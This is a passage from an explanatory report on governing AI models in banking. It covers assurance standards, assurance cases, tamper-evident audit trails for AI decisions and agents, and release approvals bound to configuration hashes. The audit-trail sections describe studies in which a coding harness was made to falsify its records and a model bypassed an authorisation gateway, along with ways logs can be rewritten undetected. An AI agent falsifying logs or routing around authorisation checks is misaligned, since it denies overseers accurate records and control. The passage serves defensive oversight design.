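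American firms more often start from the AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" means establishing what a system is for and whom it could affect, and "measure" means testing and tracking the risks found. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. The US Treasury released a version for financial institutions in February 2026, according to *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment* (Watson, 2026). Watson also reports that NIST is preparing a profile for critical infrastructure and took comments until 6 October on a draft framework for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems. Management-system standards mostly leave this work to the firm.

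### Process certificates and error rates

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management process. It lists the organisation, the activities in scope, the standard and the period of validity, but not a model's error rate. The standard requires the organisation to monitor and measure, but CEN's text defines AI objectives as those the organisation sets itself, in line with its own policy.

Suppose two banks hold the certificate, and one misreads 1% of incomes while the other misreads 10%. Each has set a target, measured its results, reported them to management and investigated the misses. The second bank's target was 12%, which its management approved because officers review every memo. An auditor might well question that reasoning, but the standard sets no maximum rate for misread incomes, so both banks can conform.

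The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists accuracy and quality management as separate areas in which the Commission has asked for standards. Each harmonised standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the law, so a firm can see which duties the presumption of conformity covers. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, so a deployer should look for them there.

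Defenders of process standards can fairly reply that an error rate is only as reliable as the process used to measure it. Someone has to choose the test documents, decide what counts as an error and keep the developers from tuning the model to the test. If nobody controlled those steps, a reported rate of 1% is weak evidence. The rate also covers only one version of a model on one set of documents, and the process determines whether anyone measures again after the supplier changes the model or freelancers begin to apply. For failures too rare to appear in a test of practical size, process evidence may be most of the evidence a firm has.

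The reply shows why a bank should want both kinds of evidence, but not that one can replace the other. When buying the language model, the bank could treat the supplier's certificate as a reason to believe that test records exist. It would then ask for the records, check whether they included invoices and run its own test if they did not. If the bank stopped at the certificate, its risk officer would know more about the supplier's management processes than about the model.

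### What an auditor can conclude

Accountants have long reported on things other than financial accounts, and in many countries this work is governed by ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. A firm makes a statement about a subject, and the accountant gathers evidence, measures the subject against criteria and gives the intended readers a written conclusion. In principle, the subject could be a language model's error rate.

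The standard recognises two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion. For *limited assurance*, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives the conclusion in a negative form, stating that nothing came to their attention that suggested a material misstatement.

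Suppose the bank states that from January to June its language model read monthly income to within 5% of the correct figure in at least 98% of card applications. For reasonable assurance, the accountant might draw a sample from the full list of applications, have qualified staff reread the original documents, and check that the logs show which version of the model ran. For limited assurance, the accountant might interview the model's owner, compare monthly error reports, and look further only if something seemed odd. If the bank's error reports left out invoices, an accountant relying on the interview and the comparison could easily miss the omission. Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage of certainty or amounts to a guarantee.

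Both levels depend on suitable criteria, which under ISAE 3000 must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "The model is trustworthy" is not reliable because two competent accountants could examine the same evidence and disagree without either making a mistake. "Within 5% in at least 98% of applications" is more reliable because they can calculate it, but it might still be incomplete or biased if the bank had quietly defined "applications" to exclude those from freelancers. Accountants also need evidence to test a criterion against, and may not have it if the bank discards the documents or the extracted figures.

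A bank is more likely to receive a SOC 2 report than a bespoke ISAE 3000 opinion. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed SOC 2 reports for service providers. An accountant examines the supplier's controls against criteria for security and, if the supplier chooses, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and *processing integrity* (whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, and describes the accountant's tests and any exceptions found.

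The bank can learn a good deal from such a report about who could alter the supplier's model and whether changes were approved, but it can seldom use the report to answer its question about income. Many reports leave out processing integrity, and even where a supplier includes it, the accountant judges processing against the supplier's own objectives for the service. A supplier may promise to return a complete response to every request without promising that the income in it is correct. The report may also list controls that the supplier assumes its customers operate. If one of them is "customers review outputs before relying on them", the supplier's clean report depends partly on the bank's credit officers doing that review.

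### Assurance cases

Process certificates and audit reports become more useful when a firm has an assurance case that sets out which claims they need to support. Safety engineers developed assurance cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants, and researchers have since adapted them to machine learning.

AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is the most detailed adaptation. It stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. For each of six stages, it sets out activities to carry out, records to produce and a template for the matching part of the argument:

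1. *Scoping* defines the learned component's task, its surroundings and the system-level requirements it must help to meet.
2. *Requirements* turns those into measurable demands on the model, such as a maximum error in the income figure.
3. *Data management* specifies and collects data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for the task.
4. *Model learning* covers training, internal testing and the reasons for the design choices.
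5. *Verification* tests the model against its requirements with data kept apart from development.
6. *Deployment* checks that the model works inside the larger system and that the system copes with the model's errors.

The bank could follow all six stages for its scoring model. For the language model, it cannot complete the third and fourth stages by itself because it has little access to the supplier's training data or design choices. It can still define the task, set the requirement, test with its own documents and check the integration. The argument then has to rely more on those tests and on fixed safeguards around the model.

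Before the designer applied, the top claim in a short case for the language model might have been that *the model extracts income accurately enough for use in setting card limits*. The argument is that this claim holds if all four subclaims hold. The test figures are invented.

| Subclaim | Evidence on file | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Reading income to within 5% in 98% of applications is accurate enough | Credit-risk calculation: on an income of $4,200, a 5% error moves the cap by $420 | The remaining errors are large and fall mostly on one group |
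| B. The model met that target in testing | 990 of 1,000 test applications were within 5% of a figure that two clerks had agreed | The clerks saw the model's answer before giving theirs |
| **C. The test applications resemble current ones (weakest link)** | A note from the project team calling the sample "representative" | Applicants send documents that the sample lacks |
| D. The version in use is the version tested | Release record and the supplier's version number | The supplier changes the model without changing the number |

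Subclaim C is the weakest because the sample contained only payslips. If a fifth of applications now rely on invoices and the model still reads payslips correctly 99% of the time, payslips contribute 0.8 × 99%, or 79.2 percentage points, to overall accuracy. To reach 98%, the model would have to read invoices correctly 94% of the time, which the test did not measure. If it read only 80% of invoices correctly, overall accuracy would be 95.2%, and freelancers would suffer most of the errors, which would also defeat subclaim A.

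In this table, a SOC 2 report on the supplier's change controls would support D. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might slightly raise confidence that the team ran the test in B as described. Neither supports C, and filing more documents of this kind would not give the bank any evidence about invoices.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, offers a way to keep a safety case current. The American safety organisation UL first published it in 2020. The developer must write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, submit it to independent assessment and track *safety performance indicators*, measurements tied to particular claims. The standard sets no pass mark for performance. An indicator for C could be the weekly share of applications that rely on anything other than payslips. If the bank had set a limit of 2%, a breach would have shown that the claim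 was no longer supported, even while the model's measured error rate on payslips stayed the same.

### When the case becomes paperwork

The best-known failure of an assurance case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after air-to-air refuelling. All fourteen people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the dangers that led to the fire.

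Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and so treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation of further work. The ministry's project team and its independent adviser still let the work pass as complete. The bank would be doing the equivalent if it wrote "further testing advisable" next to subclaim C and then signed the release.

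Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would start from what could go wrong. The inquiry also recommended that safety cases be short, easy to understand, proportionate to the risk and written by people close to the equipment instead of outside consultants. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argued in 2011 that the problem was more fundamental, because people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Leveson wanted analysts to search for ways it could be unsafe.

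Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 approach keeps the positive claim but requires authors to look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim or argument might be wrong, and to record how they resolved each one. The right-hand column of the bank's table is a simple version of this. It would help only if someone other than the project team filled it in and could delay the release until the team had answered. These proposals draw mostly on accident inquiries and engineering judgment, and there is little experimental evidence that any of them makes systems safer.

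They also conflict. Recording every doubt and its resolution makes a case longer, and Haddon-Cave blamed length and jargon for hiding the Nimrod's hazards from the people who flew and maintained it. A sensible compromise is to match the level of detail to the model's materiality. For a tool that drafts internal emails, one page of claims and doubts is probably enough. For a model whose income figure determines every card limit, the bank could keep the detailed working in a file and give the person signing the release a single page that starts with any subclaims still lacking evidence.

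## How a tamper-evident record of AI decisions is built

If the example bank's assurance case cites a test result or a release approval, a sceptical reader needs a way to tell whether anyone has edited the record since. Researchers published several designs for tamper-evident records in 2026. Most are prototypes that their designers tested on synthetic data, so they show that a bank could build such an audit trail and roughly what it would cost, but they are weaker evidence of how it would hold up in a dispute.

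### The fields of a decision record

Each field of a decision record should answer a question that someone investigating a complaint months later can be expected to ask. The table shows an example record for the freelance designer's application, with invented times and version numbers.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When did each step happen? | 3 June, from 10:02:11 (form received) to 10:09:41 (limit set) |
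| Input as received | What did the applicant send? | Form stating an income of $4,200 and asking for $8,000; four invoices |
| Retrieved documents and versions | What else did the system consult? | Credit bureau report of 3 June; the bank's guide to income documents, version 5 |
| Model and configuration | Which software ran, with which settings? | Language model 2.3; scoring model 7.1; settings file 31 |
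| Prompt | What did the bank tell the language model to do? | Instruction template 12, with the text of the invoices inserted |
| Output | What did the models return? | Income of $2,400; the memo; the estimated default risk |
| Rules applied | Which fixed rules shaped the result? | Rule table 14: risk band permits $8,000; cap is 2 × $2,400 = $4,800 |
| Tool calls | What did the AI do besides returning text and figures? | None |
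| Reviewer | Who approved the output, and what did they see? | Credit officer 118; saw the memo, did not open the invoices; approved $4,800 |
| Approval in force | Who had allowed this use of the system? | Head of cards, 2 March: language model approved for payslips only |

Software could check this record for mismatches between the two income figures, and between the documents approved for the model and those the applicant sent. The second check works only if the bank stores the approval as structured data rather than as a scanned letter.

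The reviewer field should include what the officer saw, because an officer can approve a memo with or without reading the invoices. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a design for recording the actions of AI agents that includes the text shown to the approver. The design also records separately what the model proposed, what the software ran and what changed as a result. At the bank, those would be the proposed limit, the instruction to the account software and the resulting limit on the account. All three give the same limit in the designer's case, but a record of only the proposed limit would miss any later failure.

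Structured fields also make a record easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs and searched for the policy check on one destructive command. A text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a query on the structured field returned only the right one. They chose both the failures and the queries, so an investigator with a real incident might gain less from structured fields.

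### Collecting the entries

The Brown University design by Ojewale and colleagues has three layers, which capture events, store them and let auditors use them. Small pieces of code called *emitters* capture most of the events. An engineer attaches an emitter to existing software, such as a training program or a release tool, and the emitter sends an entry to the trail whenever a relevant event occurs. These events span the life of a system and include the start of training, evaluations, deployments, changes to the instructions or settings, warnings about drift, and the opening and closing of incidents.

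People enter the approvals and waivers; a waiver permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. They can also add an *attestation*, a statement that something is true, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each of these entries includes its scope and the same model and deployment identifiers as the technical entries, so a program can compare the two. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk sectors could require the trail to contain an approval for any deployment before it happens. The bank could apply the same idea to scope by flagging every application that reaches the language model with something other than payslips.

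Ojewale and colleagues also built a small open-source version in Python. A developer adds one component to a training script and another to the web service that runs the model. A risk officer can enter an approval through a command-line form without touching the application's code. By default, the web-service component would not have preserved the designer's $2,400, because it protects privacy by recording only a *hash* of each request and response, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. It can also record a brief preview. The bank would need to keep the full text elsewhere and link to it from the trail, which the design allows.

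The prototype leaves out confidentiality, so a bank would have to add access controls and encryption. Ojewale and colleagues call the integration effort modest but report no measurements of it or of the running cost. They warn that a busy system can produce millions of records, which people can use only with tools to summarise and filter them. They leave to future field studies the questions of how auditors and regulators use such trails and whether the trails change how a firm behaves.

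### Chaining the entries

The designs protect stored entries with a hash function, usually SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the data gives a completely different one. It should be infeasible to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

A *hash chain* uses this property to link each entry to everything before it:

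H(i) = SHA-256(H(i−1) joined to record i)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the software starts from a fixed value, which in the Brown prototype is the word "GENESIS". The software stores each hash next to its record. Anyone checking the log later starts from the same fixed value, recalculates every hash and compares the results with the stored ones.

Suppose that after the designer complains, an employee changes the extracted income from $2,400 to $4,200. The change hides the misreading and makes the low limit look like the credit officer's choice. The table uses invented four-character hashes instead of real 64-character ones.

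| Entry | Hash as first stored | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four invoices received | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Income extracted: $2,400, changed to $4,200 | b09d | 31aa |
| 3. Officer approves $4,800 | 4f62 | e870 |

If the employee changes only the record, the check fails at entry 2, because the recalculated hash is 31aa and the stored one is b09d. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with 31aa, the check fails at entry 3. The software calculated that entry's stored hash, 4f62, from b09d, and the same calculation with 31aa gives e870. To pass the check, the employee has to replace the hash in entry 3 and in every later entry too.

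An employee with full access to the log can do that, because SHA-256 is public and needs no password. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a tool for recording AI-assisted work, reports about 44,600 chained entries per second on a single processor core. At that speed, the employee could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under half a minute. The new chain would pass every internal check, and only someone who had kept a copy of 4f62 would notice that it now ended in e870.

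One defence is to mix a secret key into every hash, so that only someone with the key can calculate a valid one. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to tamper with such logs, each ten entries long, by an attacker who did not have the key. The check detected every attempt, including deleted, reordered and forged entries. A bank holds its own key, so this defence works against outsiders and most staff but does little to reassure a customer who suspects the bank.

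A chain is also weakest at its end, since no later entry depends on the last one. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) deleted one randomly chosen record from a log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone exposed 88.2% of the deletions and missed only those of the final record. That percentage mainly reflects the short test logs, because a random deletion rarely hits the end of a long log. This should not reassure a bank, since an employee with something to hide may well want to delete the newest entry. When Tallam added a periodic signed statement of the latest hash, the check caught every deletion.

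A program must also turn a record into exactly the same bytes each time, or an unaltered log will fail the check. If one version of the software writes an income as 4200 and another writes it as 4200.0, the hashes will differ even though the amount is the same. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with an encoding that fixes the order of the fields and the format of numbers.

### Proving that one record belongs to the log

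To verify the designer's record in a simple chain, an auditor must recalculate every later entry up to a hash they trust, and most of those entries concern other customers. A *Merkle tree* makes the proof much shorter and keeps the other records private.

If there are four records, the software first hashes each one to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D together to get CD, and AB and CD together to get a single value called the *root*. To prove that the second record is in the tree, the bank gives the auditor the record and the hashes A and CD. The auditor hashes the record to get B, hashes A and B together to get AB, and hashes AB and CD together. If the result equals the root, the record was there when the bank calculated the root, and nobody has changed it since.

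Each time the number of records doubles, the proof grows by one hash. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 records, so proving that one record is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor sees hashes of the other customers' records but not their contents.

Merkle trees already work at a far larger scale than any bank's credit decisions. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for recording AI agents' actions, cites Certificate Transparency, whose public logs cover billions of the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Bindschaedler and colleagues combine Merkle trees with hash chains. Their software builds a tree for every 100 events, then hashes its root together with the previous batch's result, so a missing batch breaks the sequence just as a missing entry breaks a simple chain.

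### Signatures and an outside witness

A *digital signature* ties an entry to the holder of a particular private key. The holder signs with that key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. At the bank, the language-model service could sign the extracted income, and the staff login system could sign the officer's approval. Nobody could then forge the approval without the login system's key.

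The signature should cover the exact action approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm whose agent may email a document only if a person has approved that recipient and that file. The agent's own log records that a user clicked to confirm one email in a chat window, but the separate server that issues approvals has none on file for it. The click shows only that the chat software registered a confirmation under the user's account. Similarly, a signed approval that contains the application number, the amount of $4,800 and the hash of the memo is stronger evidence than "officer 118 approved", though neither would show that the officer understood the memo.

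Even with signatures and keyed hashes, the bank can still rewrite its own log, because it holds the keys. *Anchoring* limits this by having the bank regularly send its latest hash to an outside party, which keeps it with the date. The hash takes up 32 bytes and contains no customer data. If the bank later rewrites the log, the new chain will not match the hash that the outside party holds. Anchoring also exposes a bank that shows different versions of its log to different inspectors, which no check of a single log can reveal.

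Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements:

| Where the latest hash goes | What a sceptic must trust | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere outside the firm | The firm | None |
| A signed summary file | The holder of the signing key | Negligible |
| A shared public log, as for website certificates | The log's operator | Low |
| A time-stamping authority | The authority | Low |
| A public blockchain | That the network stays available | Medium |

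Bindschaedler and colleagues use a blockchain in their own design. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events, with one anchor per 100 events, would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the fees they assumed. They justify the blockchain by pointing to disputes between firms that have never agreed on a neutral party. A bank seldom has that problem, because it has an external auditor and can pay a time-stamping service, and a regulator or a court would probably accept either. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods are enough for internal audit and may be the better choice where the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

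Anchoring protects only what the bank has already anchored. If the bank sends a hash every midnight, an employee has until midnight to alter the day's entries. The bank could also delay sending a hash to gain time for changes, so the outside party should notice when one is late. If the bank loses the stored records, the anchor still proves that a log existed but can't be used to recover its contents.

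### What the protection costs to run

Bindschaedler and colleagues timed their prototype on synthetic agent activity. Plain logging took a median of 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event. Adding structured fields, chaining, Merkle trees and anchoring raised this to 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Closing a batch of 100 events caused a pause of about 4 milliseconds, or 30 milliseconds when the software also prepared and signed a blockchain transaction. On 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, the added time was about 14 microseconds per event.

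*AuditWeave* reports that its chained recording takes 93 times as long as adding an entry to a list in memory. The ratio is large because the baseline does almost nothing, and a single call to a language model takes thousands of times longer than a chained entry. Tallam's prototype took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average to reach a policy decision, but it only simulated the systems that would carry out the decision.

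If the bank handled 10,000 card applications a day and wrote ten entries for each, Bindschaedler and colleagues' figures would imply about five seconds of computing and 51 megabytes of storage a day. The invoices would take up far more space. Computing cost is therefore a poor reason for a bank to leave out the protection. The measurements omit work that is likely to cost more, such as managing keys, connecting old systems and paying people to examine mismatches.

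### Recording agents at their boundaries

An agent's actions pass through a program called a *harness*, which sends requests to the model, runs the tools the model calls and usually writes the log. Suppose the bank let its language model request missing documents and set limits itself. If the harness wrote the only record, a fault in the harness could corrupt both an action and the evidence of it.

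*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain helps when the software that writes a record falsifies it. The researchers added a hash chain to a coding harness's own record and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them. The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness, which recorded its traffic with the model and the processes it started. Comparing the ledger with the harness's record exposed all 28 falsehoods.

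The outside ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, SWE-agent's records for one supplier's model lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, though each record looked complete and orderly.

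In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules in advance, collected 84 new runs and made one careful change to a copy of each of 66 records. The comparison found 64 of the changes and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. Readers without the ledger did much worse on a similar set. By majority vote, human readers correctly flagged 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. One of the better AI readers correctly flagged 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. Even an internal auditor who reads agent logs closely would therefore probably miss many alterations that a mechanical comparison would find.

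The ledger needs to record what the agent exchanges with both the model and its tools. In a further experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false result, but the process log showed that the test had failed. This exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The equivalent at the bank would be to log requests to the language model and instructions to the account software at separate points, both controlled by teams that do not run the agent.

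The bank would have to add this itself, because none of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Their experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to credit work. Dai and colleagues also blocked every route to the model except the one they logged. This matters because in Kodathala's tests with two agent systems (*aiAuthZ*, 2026), the model performed a sensitive action through the system's built-in tools and never contacted the outside gateway that was supposed to authorise and record it.

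Tallam's five-plane architecture divides the work of recording in a similar way. The *reasoning plane* decides whether an agent's action is allowed, and four others carry out the decision: the *network* plane controls connections, the *identity* plane issues credentials, the *endpoint* plane checks the machine the agent runs on, and the *data* plane controls which information the agent receives. The reasoning plane opens an evidence record with its decision, the policy clauses behind it and the chain of people and agents through which the agent got its authority. The other four each add a signed statement of what they did. If the bank's agent set a limit, an auditor could check whether the network plane had let the instruction through and whether the identity plane had issued credentials for it.

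A shared identifier links the statements, so an auditor who has only some of them can see which others should exist. Tallam tested this on 1,000 synthetic workflows with some records withheld, and the reconstruction never excluded an action that had taken place. The result supports the logic of the design, but it does not show how often real systems would fail to send their statements, because the prototype simulated both the agent and the four enforcing planes.

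### False entries, missing entries and missing reasons

Even a perfectly preserved record can contain false information. The entry "income extracted: $2,400" accurately records what the language model returned but misstates what the designer earns, and a hash chain would preserve that error.

An event that nobody logged leaves no trace in the chain. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an officer approved every limit the bank set in March. In the other, the bank also set one limit without approval, and its AI team left that limit out of the log. The log is identical in both histories and passes every check, so an examiner who has only the log cannot tell which one happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that their recorder does not try to guarantee completeness.

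*Sequence numbers* help detect missing entries. If the software numbers each entry as it creates it, a jump from 56 to 58 shows that one went missing on its way to the store. The numbers cannot reveal an event for which the software never created an entry. They work better if another system issues them earlier. For example, if the application form assigns a number before the language model runs, an application with no recorded extraction, refusal or withdrawal is easy to spot.

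The stronger check is *reconciliation* against a record that the AI system does not write. The bank already has one in its account software, which lists every limit in force. Suppose that list shows 10,000 new limits for March and the audit trail contains 9,988 approvals. The totals would differ by 12 if 12 approvals were missing, but also if 20 limits had no approval and 8 approvals never led to a limit. The bank should therefore match individual applications in both directions instead of comparing totals. It also needs to match applications received against final decisions, because an application that got stuck in the language model would never appear on a list of limits.

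Zhao and colleagues use such comparisons to classify claims as contradicted, supported or undecidable. A single limit shown to lack an approval contradicts the claim that an officer approves every limit. To support the claim, the bank needs an independent list of all the limits and a valid approval for each. If the approval system lost an hour of data in a storage failure, the claim is undecidable for limits set in that hour, because a missing record does not prove that the officer never gave approval. The lost data is still a record-keeping failure, which an auditor should report separately.

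The proofs by Zhao and colleagues assume that the independent record used for reconciliation is accurate and that the team under examination cannot change it. If the same administrators control both the audit trail and the account software, they can remove the matching entry from each, and reconciliation will find no discrepancy.

The record also shows little about why the model misread the invoice. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between suppliers and versions, it may contain confidential material, and some contracts forbid storing it. Tallam's records do let an auditor repeat a policy decision and get the same answer, because that part of the system follows fixed rules, unlike a language model.

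### Keeping records and erasing personal data

The fields that make a decision record useful are mostly personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a firm to erase their data, but the firm can refuse if the law requires it to keep them. Even without a request, the firm should not keep personal data longer than it needs to. A hash chain makes deletion awkward because removing an entry looks the same as tampering.

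The usual remedy is to keep personal data out of the chain. The chain holds only a hash of each record, and the bank stores the record elsewhere. When the bank deletes the record, the hash remains and the chain still verifies. But a hash can reveal simple information. If the bank hashed the monthly income alone, anyone could hash every whole-dollar amount up to $100,000 in a moment and see which one matched. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the record.

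Another method is *crypto-erasure*, in which the bank encrypts each record and later destroys the key. This is useful where copies are hard to find and delete, such as in backups. Kodathala's design clears the encrypted contents of an entry but keeps its row in the log, so the chain stays unbroken.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, one master secret produces a key for each batch of events, and each batch key produces the keys for the individual events in that batch. The bank could give an auditor the key to the designer's record without exposing the other 99 in the batch. But destroying that one key would not erase the record, because the bank could produce the key again from the batch key. To erase the record, the bank would have to protect the other 99 in some other way and then destroy the batch key. A court that obtained the batch key could also read all 100 records.

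None of these methods settles the legal question. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether crypto-erasure satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether someone could still link the remaining data to a person. An entry stripped of its contents may still hold a time, an application number and an officer's name, and the bank may have another list that links the number to the designer.

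Deleting records when their retention period ends raises a similar problem. Tallam suggests that a firm can delete old records and keep the Merkle roots and proofs, or declare a date before which nobody can verify the log. For the example bank, the first option would keep the newer records fully checkable and need little storage.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend minimizing personal content and favoring metadata over raw text. That is good advice for a log of every system event, but a credit decision needs a fuller record. Without the invoices and the extracted $2,400, the bank could prove which model ran and who approved the limit, but could not tell whether the income was right. It makes more sense to keep the full content for a fixed period in a separate store that few people can open, and to record each access in the trail.

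A deletion schedule can destroy evidence that a customer needs. If the customer complains a week after the bank has erased the record, the surviving hash proves that a record existed, but neither side can read what it said. The bank can reduce that risk by suspending deletion as soon as a complaint arrives, and by telling customers before the retention period ends that they can ask for a copy.

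## How approval, change control and runtime limits are built around a model

The decision record for the designer's application contained an approval for payslips only, followed by four invoices. The language model read the invoices anyway because no software compared the approval with what the model was about to do. To prevent a repeat, the example bank needs an approval that software can enforce, a procedure for later changes, and limits that hold even when the model is wrong.

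### One release sign-off from start to finish

Suppose that, after the complaint, the cards team asks to extend the language model to invoices. SR 26-2 does not cover language models, but Morrison Foerster reports that some model-risk principles are instructive for them under the OCC's framework. The completed sign-off might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Income reader: language model 2.3, hosted by the supplier; owner, head of card operations |
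| Permitted use | Extract income and debts from payslips and typed invoices, for card applications only |
| Materiality tier | Highest: the income figure enters both the score and the cap |
| Developer's evidence | 400 applications with invoices; income within 5% in 368 (92%), against a target of 98% |
| Independent challenge | Model risk team: the sample contains no photographed invoices; the model misread 11 of 50 |
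| Conditions | Clerks read all photographed invoices, and any document where the model's figure differs from the application form by more than 10% |
| Waiver | No review of the supplier's training data, for six months |
| Approver | Head of cards, 1 December |
| Expiry | 31 May |

The model missed its target, so the team added a guard that compares its figure with the income on the application form. In the test, the guard caught 28 of the 32 misreadings. It also sent 40 correct readings to a clerk because those applicants had misstated their income. If the clerks make no mistakes, 4 errors remain in 400 applications, or 1%, and clerks read 17% of the files.

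The model risk team made its finding about photographs by asking where the 400 applications had come from. The team should also scrutinise the guard, because some applicants exaggerate their income and the guard will pass a misreading that happens to match the exaggeration. According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the reviewers' place in the organisation.

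The tier also determines who may sign off the model, and it can change without any change to the model itself. The Federal Reserve suggests that banks keep monitoring models they consider immaterial, in case the conditions of use make them material. A tool that summarises documents for staff would move up a tier as soon as someone fed its figures into the credit score.

Ojewale and colleagues propose that each approval or waiver should also link to the supporting test reports. They would record who has the authority to return the system to an earlier version, because staff need to know this before something goes wrong. The waiver has an end date because otherwise nobody would have much reason to revisit it. The whole approval also expires, so that the bank looks again at gradual developments, such as a growing share of freelancers, that no single change would bring to its attention.

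### Binding the approval to an exact configuration

An approval that names "the income reader" leaves room for someone to change the instructions the next day. The bank can instead tie the approval to particular files:

1. The release tool lists every file that shapes the system's behaviour, including the model, the instruction template, the settings, the guide to income documents and the code of the guard. It records a hash of each file.
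2. The tool hashes the whole list to produce one short value, such as 5d0a.
3. The approver digitally signs that value together with the permitted use and the expiry date.
4. Before it handles any applications, the serving system, which runs the model, recalculates the value from the files it has loaded. It starts only if the result matches a valid, unexpired signature.

If an engineer then adds one sentence to the instruction template, the value changes to, say, 91c7. Nobody has signed 91c7, so the serving system blocks the edited version. Phones use the same principle to reject apps without a valid signature.

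This check prevents the mismatch, which an audit trail would only reveal later. It follows the rule that Tallam calls *fail-closed*, under which an action goes ahead only if every relevant control explicitly allows it. But a fault in the signing service can halt card applications. To limit this, the bank could let a configuration that has already passed the check keep running for a few hours and refuse only new ones.

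The hash fixes the software but not the documents that customers send, so the serving system also needs a rule to enforce the limit on permitted use. The rule checks the type of each document and sends photographs to a clerk. If the engineers who deploy the system can also sign approvals, the signature adds little assurance. For emergencies, the bank might give a duty manager a separate key whose approvals lapse after 24 hours and go to the model risk team for review.

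### Which changes need a new approval

A hash changes completely whether someone corrects a comma or replaces the model, so the bank needs a rule that bases the amount of review on a change's possible effect.

| What has changed | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Layout of the memo | Automatic tests, then a signature from the release manager |
| Instructions on how to extract income | Full test on payslips and invoices; model risk team reviews the results |
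| Model version | The same test, plus independent challenge |
| Document type, product or customer group | New release sign-off |
| Nothing in the software, but a monitoring limit is breached or a serious error comes to light | Review of the existing approval, with the affected use suspended if necessary |

The last row is easy to overlook because no engineer has made a request. Some changes also concern people outside the model risk team. Morrison Foerster note that a bank may revisit its privacy assessment when the model, provider, data or purpose changes.

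The hardest case is a hosted model that the supplier changes without notice. The bank never receives the model file, so it can't hash the file. The signed record can include only the version name that the supplier reports, and the signature will stay valid even if the supplier alters the model behind that name. In its guidance on conventional models, the Federal Reserve recognises that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still advises banks to validate vendor products and monitor their results.

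The bank could ask for a contract that guarantees a fixed version of the model, 60 days' notice of any replacement, and access to the old version while it tests the new one. It could also run the same 200 documents through the model every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. Because of output drift, the bank first has to measure the normal variation. If one or two answers usually differ and one night fifteen do, the bank has good reason to suspect that the model has changed and to send new applications to clerks while it investigates. The test would miss changes that affect only other documents.

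The bank could avoid the problem by running a downloadable model on its own computers, where it can hash every file. It would then have to maintain and secure the model itself, and it might have to accept a less capable one.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

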